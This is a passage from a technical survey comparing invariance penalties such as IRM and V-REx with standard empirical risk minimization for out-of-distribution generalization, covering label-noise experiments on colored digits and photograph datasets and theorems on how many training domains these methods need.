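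With $n = 1000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and clean labels, the invariant classifier memorizes no examples and the spurious one memorizes 10. With 25% label noise, they memorize 250 and 255. The noise halves the difference from 10 examples to 5, so the extra weight of the invariant features is more likely to determine the outcome. More training data has the opposite effect because the right side grows with $n$.

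In a simulation with these values, ERM made almost no errors with clean labels, even on examples whose spurious features pointed to the wrong class. Its errors on those examples rose steeply with more label noise and fell with more data.

The theorem compares only two solutions, one that uses only invariant features and one that uses only spurious features. Qiao and Low point out that a classifier that mixes both can have smaller weights than either. Their result therefore gives a reason why ERM does not reach the purely invariant solution, but it does not predict how heavily ERM will rely on the spurious features.

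They also worked out how the penalties make memorizing harder. Consider IRMv1 on a single example with label 1, and let $\phi$ be the network's output, the log-odds of label 1. The penalty is the squared slope

$$\big((\sigma(\phi) - 1)\,\phi\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma(\phi)$ is the predicted probability of label 1. It is zero when the network is undecided ($\phi = 0$), peaks near $\phi = 1.28$, which is a confidence of about 78%, and falls back toward zero as the confidence approaches 100%. To memorize the example, training has to push the output over this hill. With a penalty weight of 100 and an output of 0.5, the full IRMv1 gradient is about 25 times as large as ERM's and points the other way, so a training step lowers the network's confidence. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data get over the hill.

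V-REx works on whole domains. In each step, it multiplies domain $i$'s gradient by a factor proportional to

$$1 + 2\beta\,(R_i - \bar R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk over the training domains and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty when it is added to that average. If $\beta = 100$ and one domain's risk is more than 0.005 below the average, the factor is negative and training raises the loss in that domain. Memorizing an image lowers the risk only in the image's own domain, so later steps tend to undo it.

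The IRM and V-REx penalties make it harder for a model to memorize the training labels, but they don't rule it out, since a model with zero risk in every domain satisfies both. When Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps with 25% label noise, ERM memorized the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not.

This account has two weaknesses. First, the hill exists for a single example, but the IRMv1 penalty uses the average slope over many images from a domain, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Second, memorization is measured as the share of mislabeled training images for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given, and relying on color could also raise this share. After the standard 5,000 steps at 25% noise, the share was 74.5% for ERM, 41.2% for V-REx and 26.8% for IRM. But if color follows the noisy label, as in the original dataset, a network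 that used only color would score 85% without memorizing any images. Part of the difference between the methods may therefore reflect how much they use color.

### Domains that differ enough

Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, and the V-REx penalty on a color rule grows with the square of that difference. If the rates were 86% and 84%, the average would still be 85%, but the variance of the color rule's error rates would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0001. If the penalty is added to the average error rate, the penalty weight at which a shape rule beats a color rule would rise from 40 to 1,000. A weight that large also magnifies every accidental difference between the domains.

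Qiao and Low tried to reproduce the structure of Colored MNIST with photographs from two standard datasets. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond, but very few of the blond people are men. From these they made Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, each with two training domains, and gave the second domain twice as many exceptions to these patterns as the first.

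Colored MNIST has the same ratio, with exceptions making up 10% of one domain and 20% of the other. Exceptions are much rarer in the two photograph datasets, so the same ratio gives a much smaller difference between domains. Qiao and Low put that difference at less than 2 percentage points in both datasets. Their group counts imply slightly more for Waterbirds+, where exceptions make up about 3.4% of one domain and 6.6% of the other. In CelebA+, the shares are about 0.6% and 1.1%.

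Small training batches make such differences even harder to use. With 32 pictures per Waterbirds+ domain in a batch, the first domain averages about one exception and the second about two, so chance can easily reverse their order. The original colored-digit experiment avoided this problem by computing the penalty on all 25,000 images in each domain at every step.

### The size of the shift

The penalties' margin over standard training also depends on how far the test domain is from the training domains. The accuracy of a color rule in any domain is the share of digits there whose color agrees with the label, while a shape rule is 75% accurate in every domain.

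| Agreement of color and label at test | Color rule | Shape rule | Gain from using shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the original test) | 10 | 75 | 65 |
| 50% (color means nothing) | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 85% (the training average) | 85 | 75 | −10 |

If the correlation weakens only from 85% to 80%, ignoring color makes the predictor worse. The original test domain is close to the most favorable case for the penalties.

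*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found a similar reversal with a different kind of shift. Networks were trained on handwritten digits with ERM and more than 20 domain generalization methods, then tested at ten levels of added pixel noise. Some methods did much better than ERM under heavy noise but much worse under light noise. Networks that were best at one noise level were often far from the best at higher levels, and a slight increase in noise could reduce their accuracy by more than 10%.

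The ERM network relied on small local patterns in the image, which predict the digit well until noise covers them. Larger networks narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Pixel noise is closer to diversity shift than to a reversed correlation, so these experiments do not measure how IRM's lead changes with color. They show that the ranking at one degree of shift can be wrong for other degrees.

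### What happens on photographs

Ye and colleagues ran the same methods on colored digits and on two sets of photographs dominated by correlation shift. One was a version of CelebA in which gender predicts hair color in training. The other was NICO, where the task is to tell animals from vehicles. In its training photographs, animals mostly appear in forests and on grass, and vehicles on snow and beaches. The table lists their accuracies, published in 2022, alongside the strength of each spurious correlation, calculated from their image counts.

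| | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature agrees with label, training domains | 90% and 80% | 96% and 92% | 98% and 95% |
| Spurious feature agrees with label, test domain | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| ERM | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| IRM | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |
| V-REx | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |

IRM beats ERM by 30 points on the colored digits, but it trails ERM by about two points on CelebA, and its lead on NICO is within the margin of error. V-REx matches ERM on both CelebA and NICO. None of the 15 specialized algorithms clearly beat ERM on CelebA. Only one did on NICO, by about two points, and it was not an invariance penalty.

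A lack of test data for tuning can't explain this. Ye and colleagues used oracle selection on CelebA. On NICO, they selected models using a separate set of photographs in which the scene was unrelated to the answer. Selecting this way should favor a model that ignores the scene.

The size of the shift may explain some of the result on CelebA, where gender becomes uninformative at test but its correlation with the label does not reverse. It does not explain the result on NICO, where the correlation reverses as completely as on the digits. A classifier that used only the scene would get 10% on NICO, and ERM gets 72%. ERM must therefore have relied mostly on the animals and vehicles, although the scene predicted the class correctly at least 95% of the time in training. Pretraining cannot explain this, because the NICO networks started from random weights.

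The remaining differences are what one would expect from the noise and domain gaps. It is almost always clear whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, so the object can predict the label almost perfectly, as shape does on colored digits without noise. The training domains are also only 2.4 points apart on NICO and 3.8 on CelebA. A scene is probably also harder to recognize than a color, so a model would be less likely to use it as a shortcut.

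Qiao and Low tested the role of noise by adding wrong labels to their bird and face datasets. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and again tuned with data from the test distribution. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious attribute where the model is least accurate.

| Dataset | Added wrong labels | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
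| Waterbirds+ | 0% | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Waterbirds+ | 10% | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| Waterbirds+ | 25% | 50.4 | 47.8 | 51.9 |
| CelebA+ | 0% | 71.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
| CelebA+ | 10% | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| CelebA+ | 25% | 55.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 |

Adding noise makes every method perform much worse but does not restore the win. IRM is behind ERM in five of the six rows, and its one lead is smaller than its standard error of 4.3 points. V-REx is ahead of ERM in four rows, by at most 4.5 points, and 5 points behind in the last row. On a similar dataset of online comments with no added noise, ERM reached 69.2%, V-REx 64.5% and IRM 60.3%.

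They also ran the original Waterbirds and CelebA with each group as its own domain. These domains differ as much as possible, but the penalties still gained little. With clean labels, V-REx beat ERM by 0.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, and with 10% noise both penalties did worse than ERM. ERM trained on equal numbers of images from every group here, which removes the correlation between background and bird from the pooled data and left the penalties as little to correct as on the two easy problems in DomainBed.

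Label noise without a strong spurious feature does not give the penalties an advantage over ERM either. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 82.0% with 10% wrong labels, compared with 81.4% for V-REx and 80.4% for IRM. The order was the same with 25% wrong labels.

One explanation Qiao and Low offer is that a pretrained network needs so few training steps that it has little time to memorize wrong labels. Their measurements fit this. On Waterbirds+ with 25% noise, ERM fitted 35% of the wrong labels, about half its share on the digits. IRM and V-REx fitted slightly more than ERM, so the penalties no longer had the advantage they seemed to have on colored digits. Qiao and Low also suggest that a person's gender may be harder for a network to recognize than blond hair, in which case ERM would have no easy shortcut.

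These experiments added noise to the photographs but left the two training domains of Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ nearly alike. They therefore do not show whether the penalties would win on photographs with both noisy labels and a 10-point gap between the domains, as in Colored MNIST.

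## When can an invariance method be proved better than standard training?

Invariance penalties beat ERM clearly on colored digits but hardly at all on photographs. Several theorems help explain the difference by stating conditions under which an invariance method must beat ERM. Roughly, the conditions are that ERM relies on a spurious feature even with plenty of data, the training domains vary that feature in enough independent ways, and the feature misleads in the test domain. Most of the proofs assume that features combine linearly and that every domain supplies unlimited data, so they measure data requirements by the number of domains.

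### Why ERM uses spurious features it does not need

On colored digits, ERM relies on color because color predicts the noisy labels better than shape does. But a network can also rely on the background when an animal's shape determines the label perfectly, so there must be another reason in that case. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* studies such cases through tasks that ought to be easy. The invariant features determine the label without error and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature is a single number, $+B$ or $-B$, that depends only on the label. The classifier receives the invariant and spurious features separately, so it doesn't have to disentangle them.

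The simplest such task has one invariant feature, equal to the label $y = \pm 1$, and one spurious feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$. This gives four kinds of input, like cows and camels on grass and sand. The maximum-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, ignores the spurious feature here even if $p$ is 0.99. A strong correlation alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the theory adds two causes.

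The first is a geometric skew. Real cows vary in appearance, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate more of them correctly. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the invariant features that separate all the training examples with a margin of 1. Let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority alone, the cows on sand and camels on grass. The minority has far fewer examples, so $w_{\min}$ is much smaller. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and something like $w_{\min}$ for the minority. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that reaches this margin with the smallest weights, so it uses the background. Qiao and Low's theorem on noisy labels compares weights in a similar way, but here every label is correct.

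For $B = 1$, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the spurious feature satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1.$$

Reversing the background lowers an example's margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$. If $\|w_{\min}\|$ is less than a sixteenth of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, then $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds 0.5, so the reversal changes the predicted class of an example with a margin of 1. As the correlation weakens, the minority grows, the two norms get closer, and the upper bound forces $w_{\text{sp}}$ toward zero.

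The other cause, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. The first gradient steps treat all examples alike, so they push the spurious weight up in proportion to $2p - 1$. Later steps would undo this, but by then the losses are small and so are the gradients. On data without a geometric skew, the spurious feature's contribution to the output, relative to that of the invariant features, after training time $t$ lies between

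$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ and $O$ leave out constant factors. Both bounds are zero when $p = 0.5$ and grow with $p$. Decay at the rate $1/\ln t$ is extremely slow: halving the reliance takes the square of the training time, for example a million steps where a thousand had been enough.

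An experiment isolated the effect of statistical skew on neural networks. The researchers made two copies of an image set, one in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the feature must come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects.

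The upper bounds also show that, in these easy tasks, a linear classifier hardly uses the spurious feature when neither skew is present, so an invariance method can improve on it only slightly. When a skew is present, ERM fails, but showing that an invariance penalty does better requires a separate proof.

### How many training domains IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that IRM can beat standard training and showed when this guarantee fails. If the data are linear, IRM needs more training domains than there are spurious dimensions. With too few domains, it selects a predictor that relies on spurious features.

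In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. It then shifts the average of two groups of normally distributed features:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad z_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_d,\; \sigma_d^2 I).$$

The invariant features have the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in every domain. The spurious features have $s$ dimensions, and their $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ depend on the domain $d$. The learner receives only a mixture $x = f(z_{\text{inv}}, z_{\text{spu}})$, from which both groups of features can in principle be recovered. There are $N$ training domains, with unlimited data in each.

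For a linear $f$, the exact result has two parts:

- If $N > s$, then apart from degenerate coincidences, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores $z_{\text{spu}}$. IRM's solution is then the best predictor that uses only invariant features.
- If $N \le s$ and the vectors $\mu_d$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses $z_{\text{spu}}$ also satisfies the constraint. Its risk is lower than that of the best invariant predictor, so IRM's optimum relies on spurious features.

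The proof comes down to counting equations. Take a direction $v$ of length 1 in the spurious space and use $v \cdot z_{\text{spu}}$ as a feature. Its best coefficient in domain $d$ is $2\,v\cdot\mu_d/\sigma_d^2$. The IRM constraint accepts the feature if this coefficient is the same number $c$ in every domain:

$$2\,v\cdot\mu_d = c\,\sigma_d^2 \qquad \text{for } d = 1, \dots, N.$$

These are $N$ linear equations in $s + 1$ unknowns, the entries of $v$ and the number $c$. They always have a nonzero solution when $N \le s$, and usually have none when $N > s$.

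A small example shows how bad the extra solution can be. Suppose there are two spurious features, background and lighting, with averages $\mu_1 = (2, 1)$ in one training domain and $\mu_2 = (1, 2)$ in the other, and one invariant feature with average 1. All variances are 1, and the classes are equally common. The average of each spurious feature changes between the domains, but their sum has average 3 in both, so the sum appears invariant.

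The invariant feature alone gives 84% accuracy. Adding the sum raises this to 99% in both training domains and still satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM ranks the combined predictor above the invariant one. The combined predictor's accuracy is 7% in a test domain with averages $(-2, -1)$. A third training domain with averages $(-1, 1)$ would have ruled it out, because the sum has average zero there.

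In this example, the sum would be right 98% of the time even without the invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that when $N \le s$, some predictor that uses only spurious features satisfies the constraint. This predictor beats the invariant predictor in every training domain where its spurious feature separates the classes more widely than the invariant features do.

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that roughly $D - r + D/r$ domains are enough, where $D$ is the dimension of the input and $r$ that of the representation. For an image with 10,000 pixel values and ten invariant features, that is about 11,000 domains. The newer count depends only on the number of spurious dimensions, and there is a proof that fewer domains are not enough. It also fits Aubin and colleagues' linear tests, where IRMv1 needed about six domains to handle five spurious features.

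Even the smaller number of training domains is hard to reach. PACS has three training domains once one is held out for testing, and photographs probably vary in far more than three spurious ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived similar results for V-REx and other successors, so changing the penalty does not remove the requirement.

### Why nonlinear networks make the guarantee weaker

With a nonlinear network, even $s + 1$ domains may not be enough. In high dimensions, almost all of a domain's examples have spurious features inside a ball around that domain's average. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them. The classifier on top is the one ERM would choose, so the model ignores the spurious features on nearly all the training data but behaves like ERM elsewhere.

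Take the case where every $\sigma_d$ is 1, and choose a number $\epsilon > 1$ that sets the size of the balls. The constructed predictor then equals the best invariant predictor on all but a fraction

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{s}{8}\,\min\big(\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon-1)^2\big)\Big)$$

of the training data, and its IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, apart from a factor that grows with $s$ and with the size of the averages. For $s = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the fraction is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so no realistic training set would contain a single example that gives the predictor away.

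In a test domain whose average lies well outside all the balls, the same predictor matches ERM on nearly every example. If the spurious features there point strongly enough to the wrong label, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction for the few test examples inside the balls.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. Their conclusion goes further than their proof, which shows that a bad near-optimal solution exists but not that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the network can recognize each domain and memorize the right behavior for it. This rules out colored digits, since the same two colors occur in every domain, but hospitals with visibly different scanners might meet the condition.

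If the training domains covered the whole range of possible domains, there would be no region outside the training data where the network's predictions could go wrong. But then ERM, or training on the worst domain, should do well too.

### When the practical penalty accepts the wrong predictor

The theorems so far concern the number of domains, but Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding domains cannot fix, because it comes from the gap between ideal IRM and the gradient penalty in IRMv1. They used their two-bit version of colored digits, in which shape $X_1$, color $X_2$ and label $Y$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. Shape now differs from the label only 10% of the time, and color differs from it 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other.

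Consider predictors of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ under squared loss. Write $a = 0.8$ for the correlation of shape with the label and $b_d$ for that of color, which is 0.6 in one domain and 0.5 in the other. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_d = w_1 a + w_2 b_d$$

in both domains. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$, which has two kinds of solution. If $w_2 = 0$, the predictor uses shape alone with $w_1 = a$, or outputs zero. If $w_2 \ne 0$, then

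$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.33.$$

The solution with $w_2 \approx 0.33$ uses color but has zero penalty. Its training loss is lower than the shape rule's, so IRMv1 approaches it as the penalty weight grows. The table compares the predictors, with losses from Kamath and colleagues.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on color | Loss, 20% domain | Loss, 25% domain | Loss when color is wrong 90% of the time |
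|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very heavy penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on color more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the reversed domain. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would help. The IRMv1 predictor is overconfident when shape and color agree, with outputs of magnitude 0.96 against average labels of 0.95 in one domain and 0.93 in the other. It is underconfident when they disagree, with outputs of magnitude 0.29 against averages of 0.38 and 0.50. The two errors cancel exactly in both domains, so the penalty is zero. Ideal IRM would reject this predictor because a classifier that could adjust each output separately would choose different values in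 the two domains.

Adding more training domains of the same kind does not help. Any predictor with zero penalty in two of them has zero penalty in all of them, and the solution that uses color still has the lowest training loss as long as color's average error rate stays below about 29%.

The extra solutions exist only if shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). With log loss, the 14.6% limit drops to 7.7%. The original colored digits avoid the problem because 25% of their labels are wrong. Cleaner labels therefore weaken the case for IRMv1 in two ways, because ERM has less to gain from color and a predictor that uses color can satisfy the penalty.

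The practical damage was smaller than the theory predicts. All the predictors in the table except the constant one choose the label that shape indicates, so they differ in confidence but not accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and color in separate branches.

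With limited data, chance differences between samples can also make every useful predictor look slightly non-invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three domains in which shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time. When they shifted the error rates of shape and color by half a percentage point or less, only the constant zero predictor satisfied the exact gradient condition. IRMv1 still worked at small penalty weights but switched to the zero predictor at large ones. A user therefore can't make the penalty as heavy as possible, even though the proofs for ideal IRM treat the constraint as exact.

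### Which kinds of shift give IRM an advantage

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of unlimited data and compares how many training examples each method needs. The result depends on what makes the spurious feature predictive.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common from one domain to the next, but the relation between the complete input and the label stays the same. ERM and IRM then have the same target, the average label given the input, and IRM has no advantage. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors that contains this target, and the loss is at most $L$. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability at least $1 - \delta$, ERM needs

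$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. For a large $\mathcal{H}$, IRM needs the same expression with a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidate predictors and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 4% more data.

ERM stays biased toward the spurious feature, however much data it is trained on, when the label influences that feature, which Ahuja and colleagues call the anti-causal case, or when a hidden factor influences both, which is confounding. But a version of IRM that allows a small penalty $\epsilon$ comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the desired weights, using a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. This holds for linear relations and for polynomials of degree $p$, if the number of suitably varied training domains grows like $n^p$, where $n$ is the dimension of the data. For ten dimensions and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of a hundred domains.

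Their experiment with four versions of colored digits illustrates the distinction. In the original version, the color depends on the noisy label, so the color is anti-causal. In the selection version, they left the labels clean, colored the digits at random, and then kept mostly those whose color matched the label. Color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in both versions. IRM clearly beat ERM on the original version, but the two were similar on the selection version. So reversing the correlation between color and label is not enough for IRM to win. IRM also beat ERM on a confounded version, though its error of 45% (against 70% for ERM) was only slightly better than guessing.

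This may be the best theoretical explanation for the results on photographs. When people label pictures by looking at the animal, the background adds no information about the label beyond what the animal provides, so the shift is close to covariate shift. The same is true of the easy tasks with geometric and statistical skews, yet ERM fails on them. These results are compatible because Ahuja and colleagues assume that training finds the best candidate in a finite set, while the skews affect which of many perfectly fitting classifiers gradient descent reaches. An invariance method might still help with the skews, but these theorems do not establish that it does.

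### Algorithms that need fewer domains

IRM uses only one fact about the spurious features, that their relation to the label changes. Other algorithms use more of the structure that Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proposed finding the spurious directions directly, removing them, and then training with ERM on what remains. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

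1. In each training domain, average the inputs that have label $+1$.
2. Subtract the overall mean of these averages and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary.
3. Remove the $s$ directions with the most variation.
4. Train a linear classifier on the remaining directions with ERM.

Invariant features contribute the same amount to every domain's average, so they vanish in the second step, and the averages differ only along spurious directions. In the earlier example with background and lighting, the three averages, with the invariant feature listed first, are $(1, 2, 1)$, $(1, 1, 2)$ and $(1, -1, 1)$. Their differences all have a zero in the first place and together span the other two dimensions. Two domains would give only one difference, which would miss one spurious direction. ISR-Mean therefore needs at least $s + 1$ domains, like IRM, but it avoids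 IRM's difficult optimization problem and is guaranteed to find the right answer under the model.

A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares spreads instead of averages and needs only two domains. Let $\Sigma_d$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs with label $+1$ in domain $d$, and let $B$ be the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the input. Then

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^{\top}.$$

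ISR-Cov takes the difference between two domains' class-conditional feature covariances. The invariant features cancel, and the difference contains all $s$ spurious directions at once. ISR-Cov then keeps the directions in which the difference is zero and trains ERM on those. With only one domain, no method could tell the invariant features from the spurious ones.

This saving depends on the strong assumption that the variances of all the spurious features change by the same factor between domains. If one spurious feature had the same variance in both domains, ISR-Cov would misclassify it as invariant. With limited data, similar variances are also hard to distinguish from equal ones, so Wang and colleagues added a version that combines many pairs of domains.

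Wang and colleagues also proved that having more classes can reduce the number of domains needed. With $k$ classes whose averages vary independently, $\lceil s/k \rceil + 1$ domains are enough, so a problem with 20 spurious dimensions and ten classes would need only three. For regression the number is again $s + 1$. Real images do not follow the linear model, so they applied their algorithms to the internal features of trained networks. They report better worst-case accuracy on several real datasets, although the theorems do not cover that use.

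Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allowed the spurious features to have more complicated covariances. In each domain, the covariance is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, drawn independently for every domain. Their algorithm splits the training domains into separate groups and uses one group per round. In each round, it looks for the largest projection $U$ for which

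$$U\,\mathbb{E}_d\big[XX^{\top}\mid Y\big]\,U^{\top}$$

is the same matrix in every domain of the group. Invariant features always pass this test. Some combinations of spurious features pass by chance, but a constant number of domains (apart from logarithmic factors) is enough to remove about half of the spurious dimensions. The next round uses fresh domains, whose random parts are independent of the first group's, so combinations that survived by chance are unlikely to survive again.

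The algorithm halves the number of spurious dimensions each round, so it needs on the order of $\log s$ domains to remove $s$ of them. Removing 1,000 takes about ten rounds. The probability that it finds the best invariant predictor approaches 1 exponentially fast as $s$ grows.

Chen and colleagues also showed that the older methods can still fail with the added randomness. With $s$ or fewer domains, a purely spurious feature still satisfies IRM's constraint. For ERM, they proved that in some cases any linear classifier above a certain accuracy in all the training domains is wrong at least half the time once the spurious averages change sign. On simulated data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy when every method used the same 3 to 15 domains.

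Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains under the same assumptions, so the logarithm isn't a fundamental limit. But they call the algorithm extremely brittle because it depends on the exact data model. The same objection applies to some extent to ISR-Cov. Theorems that require few domains often depend on strong assumptions about the data.

### When the invariant features change in frequency

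All these algorithms assume that the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, at least within each class, but in practice that distribution often changes. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of smoking. It affects the risk of lung cancer in the same way everywhere, so it is an invariant feature, but some hospitals see more smokers than others.

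V-REx requires equal risk in every training domain, but even the right predictor may not have it. Suppose the right predictor errs on 10% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers. Its error rate is 14% in a hospital where 20% of patients smoke and 22% in one where 60% smoke. V-REx penalizes this difference, even though it comes only from the share of patients who smoke.

Weighted risk invariance removes the difference by weighting each patient by how common that type of patient is in the other hospital. The weighted error in the first hospital is

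$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.068,$$

and in the second it is $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.3$, which is also 0.068. More generally, let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the densities of the invariant features in two domains. A predictor that ignores spurious features has equal weighted risks whenever the weights satisfy

$$\alpha(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_i(x_{\text{inv}}) = \beta(x_{\text{inv}})\,p_j(x_{\text{inv}}).$$

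Wong and colleagues proved the converse for linear regression in which the label causes the spurious features. With more than $s$ domains in general position, the same number as for IRM, a linear model with equal weighted risks puts no weight on the spurious features. They report that IRM would also find the right predictor here with unlimited data, but that it performs poorly with limited data when the frequencies change.

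Computing the weights requires the density of the invariant features, but finding those features is the problem the method is meant to solve. In practice, the algorithm alternates between estimating the density and training the predictor. The theorem describes models that meet the condition with suitable weights, so it does not guarantee that the alternation will produce such a model. Wong and colleagues report that the method beat widely used baselines on colored digits and DomainBed datasets when the frequency of the invariant features changed.

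Ideal IRM can also fail when the frequencies of feature values change between domains, because invariance only rules out features whose relationship to the label changes. Kamath and colleagues constructed data with two features, each of which supports an invariant predictor. One feature is equally informative in every domain. The other is uninformative when it equals 0, which is rare in the training domains but almost always the case in some test domains. IRM selects the second feature because it gives a lower training loss, and the resulting predictor is no better than a constant in the worst domain.

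### Which assumptions can be checked from training data?

A user can test for covariate shift by training a model with and without the domain label as an extra input. If the domain label improves predictions on held-out data from the training domains, the relation between input and label differs between domains, and IRM can have an advantage. On the original colored digits, a red 7 has label 1 with probability 0.96 in one domain and 0.92 in the other, so the domain label helps. With photographs and limited data, a difference that small would be hard to detect.

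The data only partly determine the number of spurious dimensions. In the linear model, the differences between class averages from $N$ domains span at most $N - 1$ dimensions. If they span fewer, additional domains have stopped revealing new spurious directions, and there are probably enough domains. If they span all $N - 1$, the data can't show whether there are more spurious directions. It is easy to measure whether the variances differ between domains, as ISR-Cov requires, but with few domains nobody can verify that the covariances vary as randomly as iterative feature matching assumes.

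Training data cannot confirm that an invariant relation will hold in new domains. Kamath and colleagues described a continuously changing family of domains in which only the reliability of color varies at first, and only the reliability of shape varies later. A learner could see infinitely many domains from the first part and still be wrong about the second. Kamath and colleagues also proved that two domains are almost always enough for ideal IRM to identify the invariant predictors if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the domains vary analytically (a strict form of smoothness). However, these conditions are also assumptions about unseen domains.

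The table summarizes the results, where $s$ is the number of spurious dimensions. Every row except the two on kinds of shift assumes unlimited data in each domain.

| Result | Assumed data model | Training domains needed | Proved advantage over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear | Normally distributed features, linear mixing | $s + 1$ | Ignores spurious features |
| IRMv1, nonlinear | Same features, nonlinear mixing | Enough to cover the possible domains | None |
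| IRM, covariate shift | Same relation between full input and label everywhere | Any number | None |
| IRM, anti-causal or confounded shift | Polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ dimensions | On the order of $n^p$ | Gets close to the invariant predictor, while ERM stays biased |
| ISR-Mean | Same as linear IRM | $s + 1$ | Ignores spurious features, without a hard optimization |
| ISR-Cov | Spurious variances all change by one factor | 2 | Ignores spurious features |
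| Iterative feature matching | Spurious covariances vary randomly | On the order of $\log s$ | Ignores spurious features where ERM can do worse than chance |
| Weighted risk invariance | Linear regression, invariant features change in frequency | $s + 1$ | Ignores spurious features |

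## Does aligning features across domains beat standard training?

Feature alignment beats ERM by a small margin at best. CORAL, the strongest alignment method on DomainBed's photographic datasets, leads ERM by 0.2 points on average in one version of the benchmark and by about a point in the other. Better hyperparameters for ERM close the gap.

Unlike IRM, most alignment methods ignore the label and only require the features to have the same distribution in every domain. That causes trouble when a class is more common in one domain than in another.

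### How CORAL works

CORAL (correlation alignment) began as a method for domain adaptation. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, trained a network on labeled images from one domain together with unlabeled images from the test domain. Each training step has four parts:

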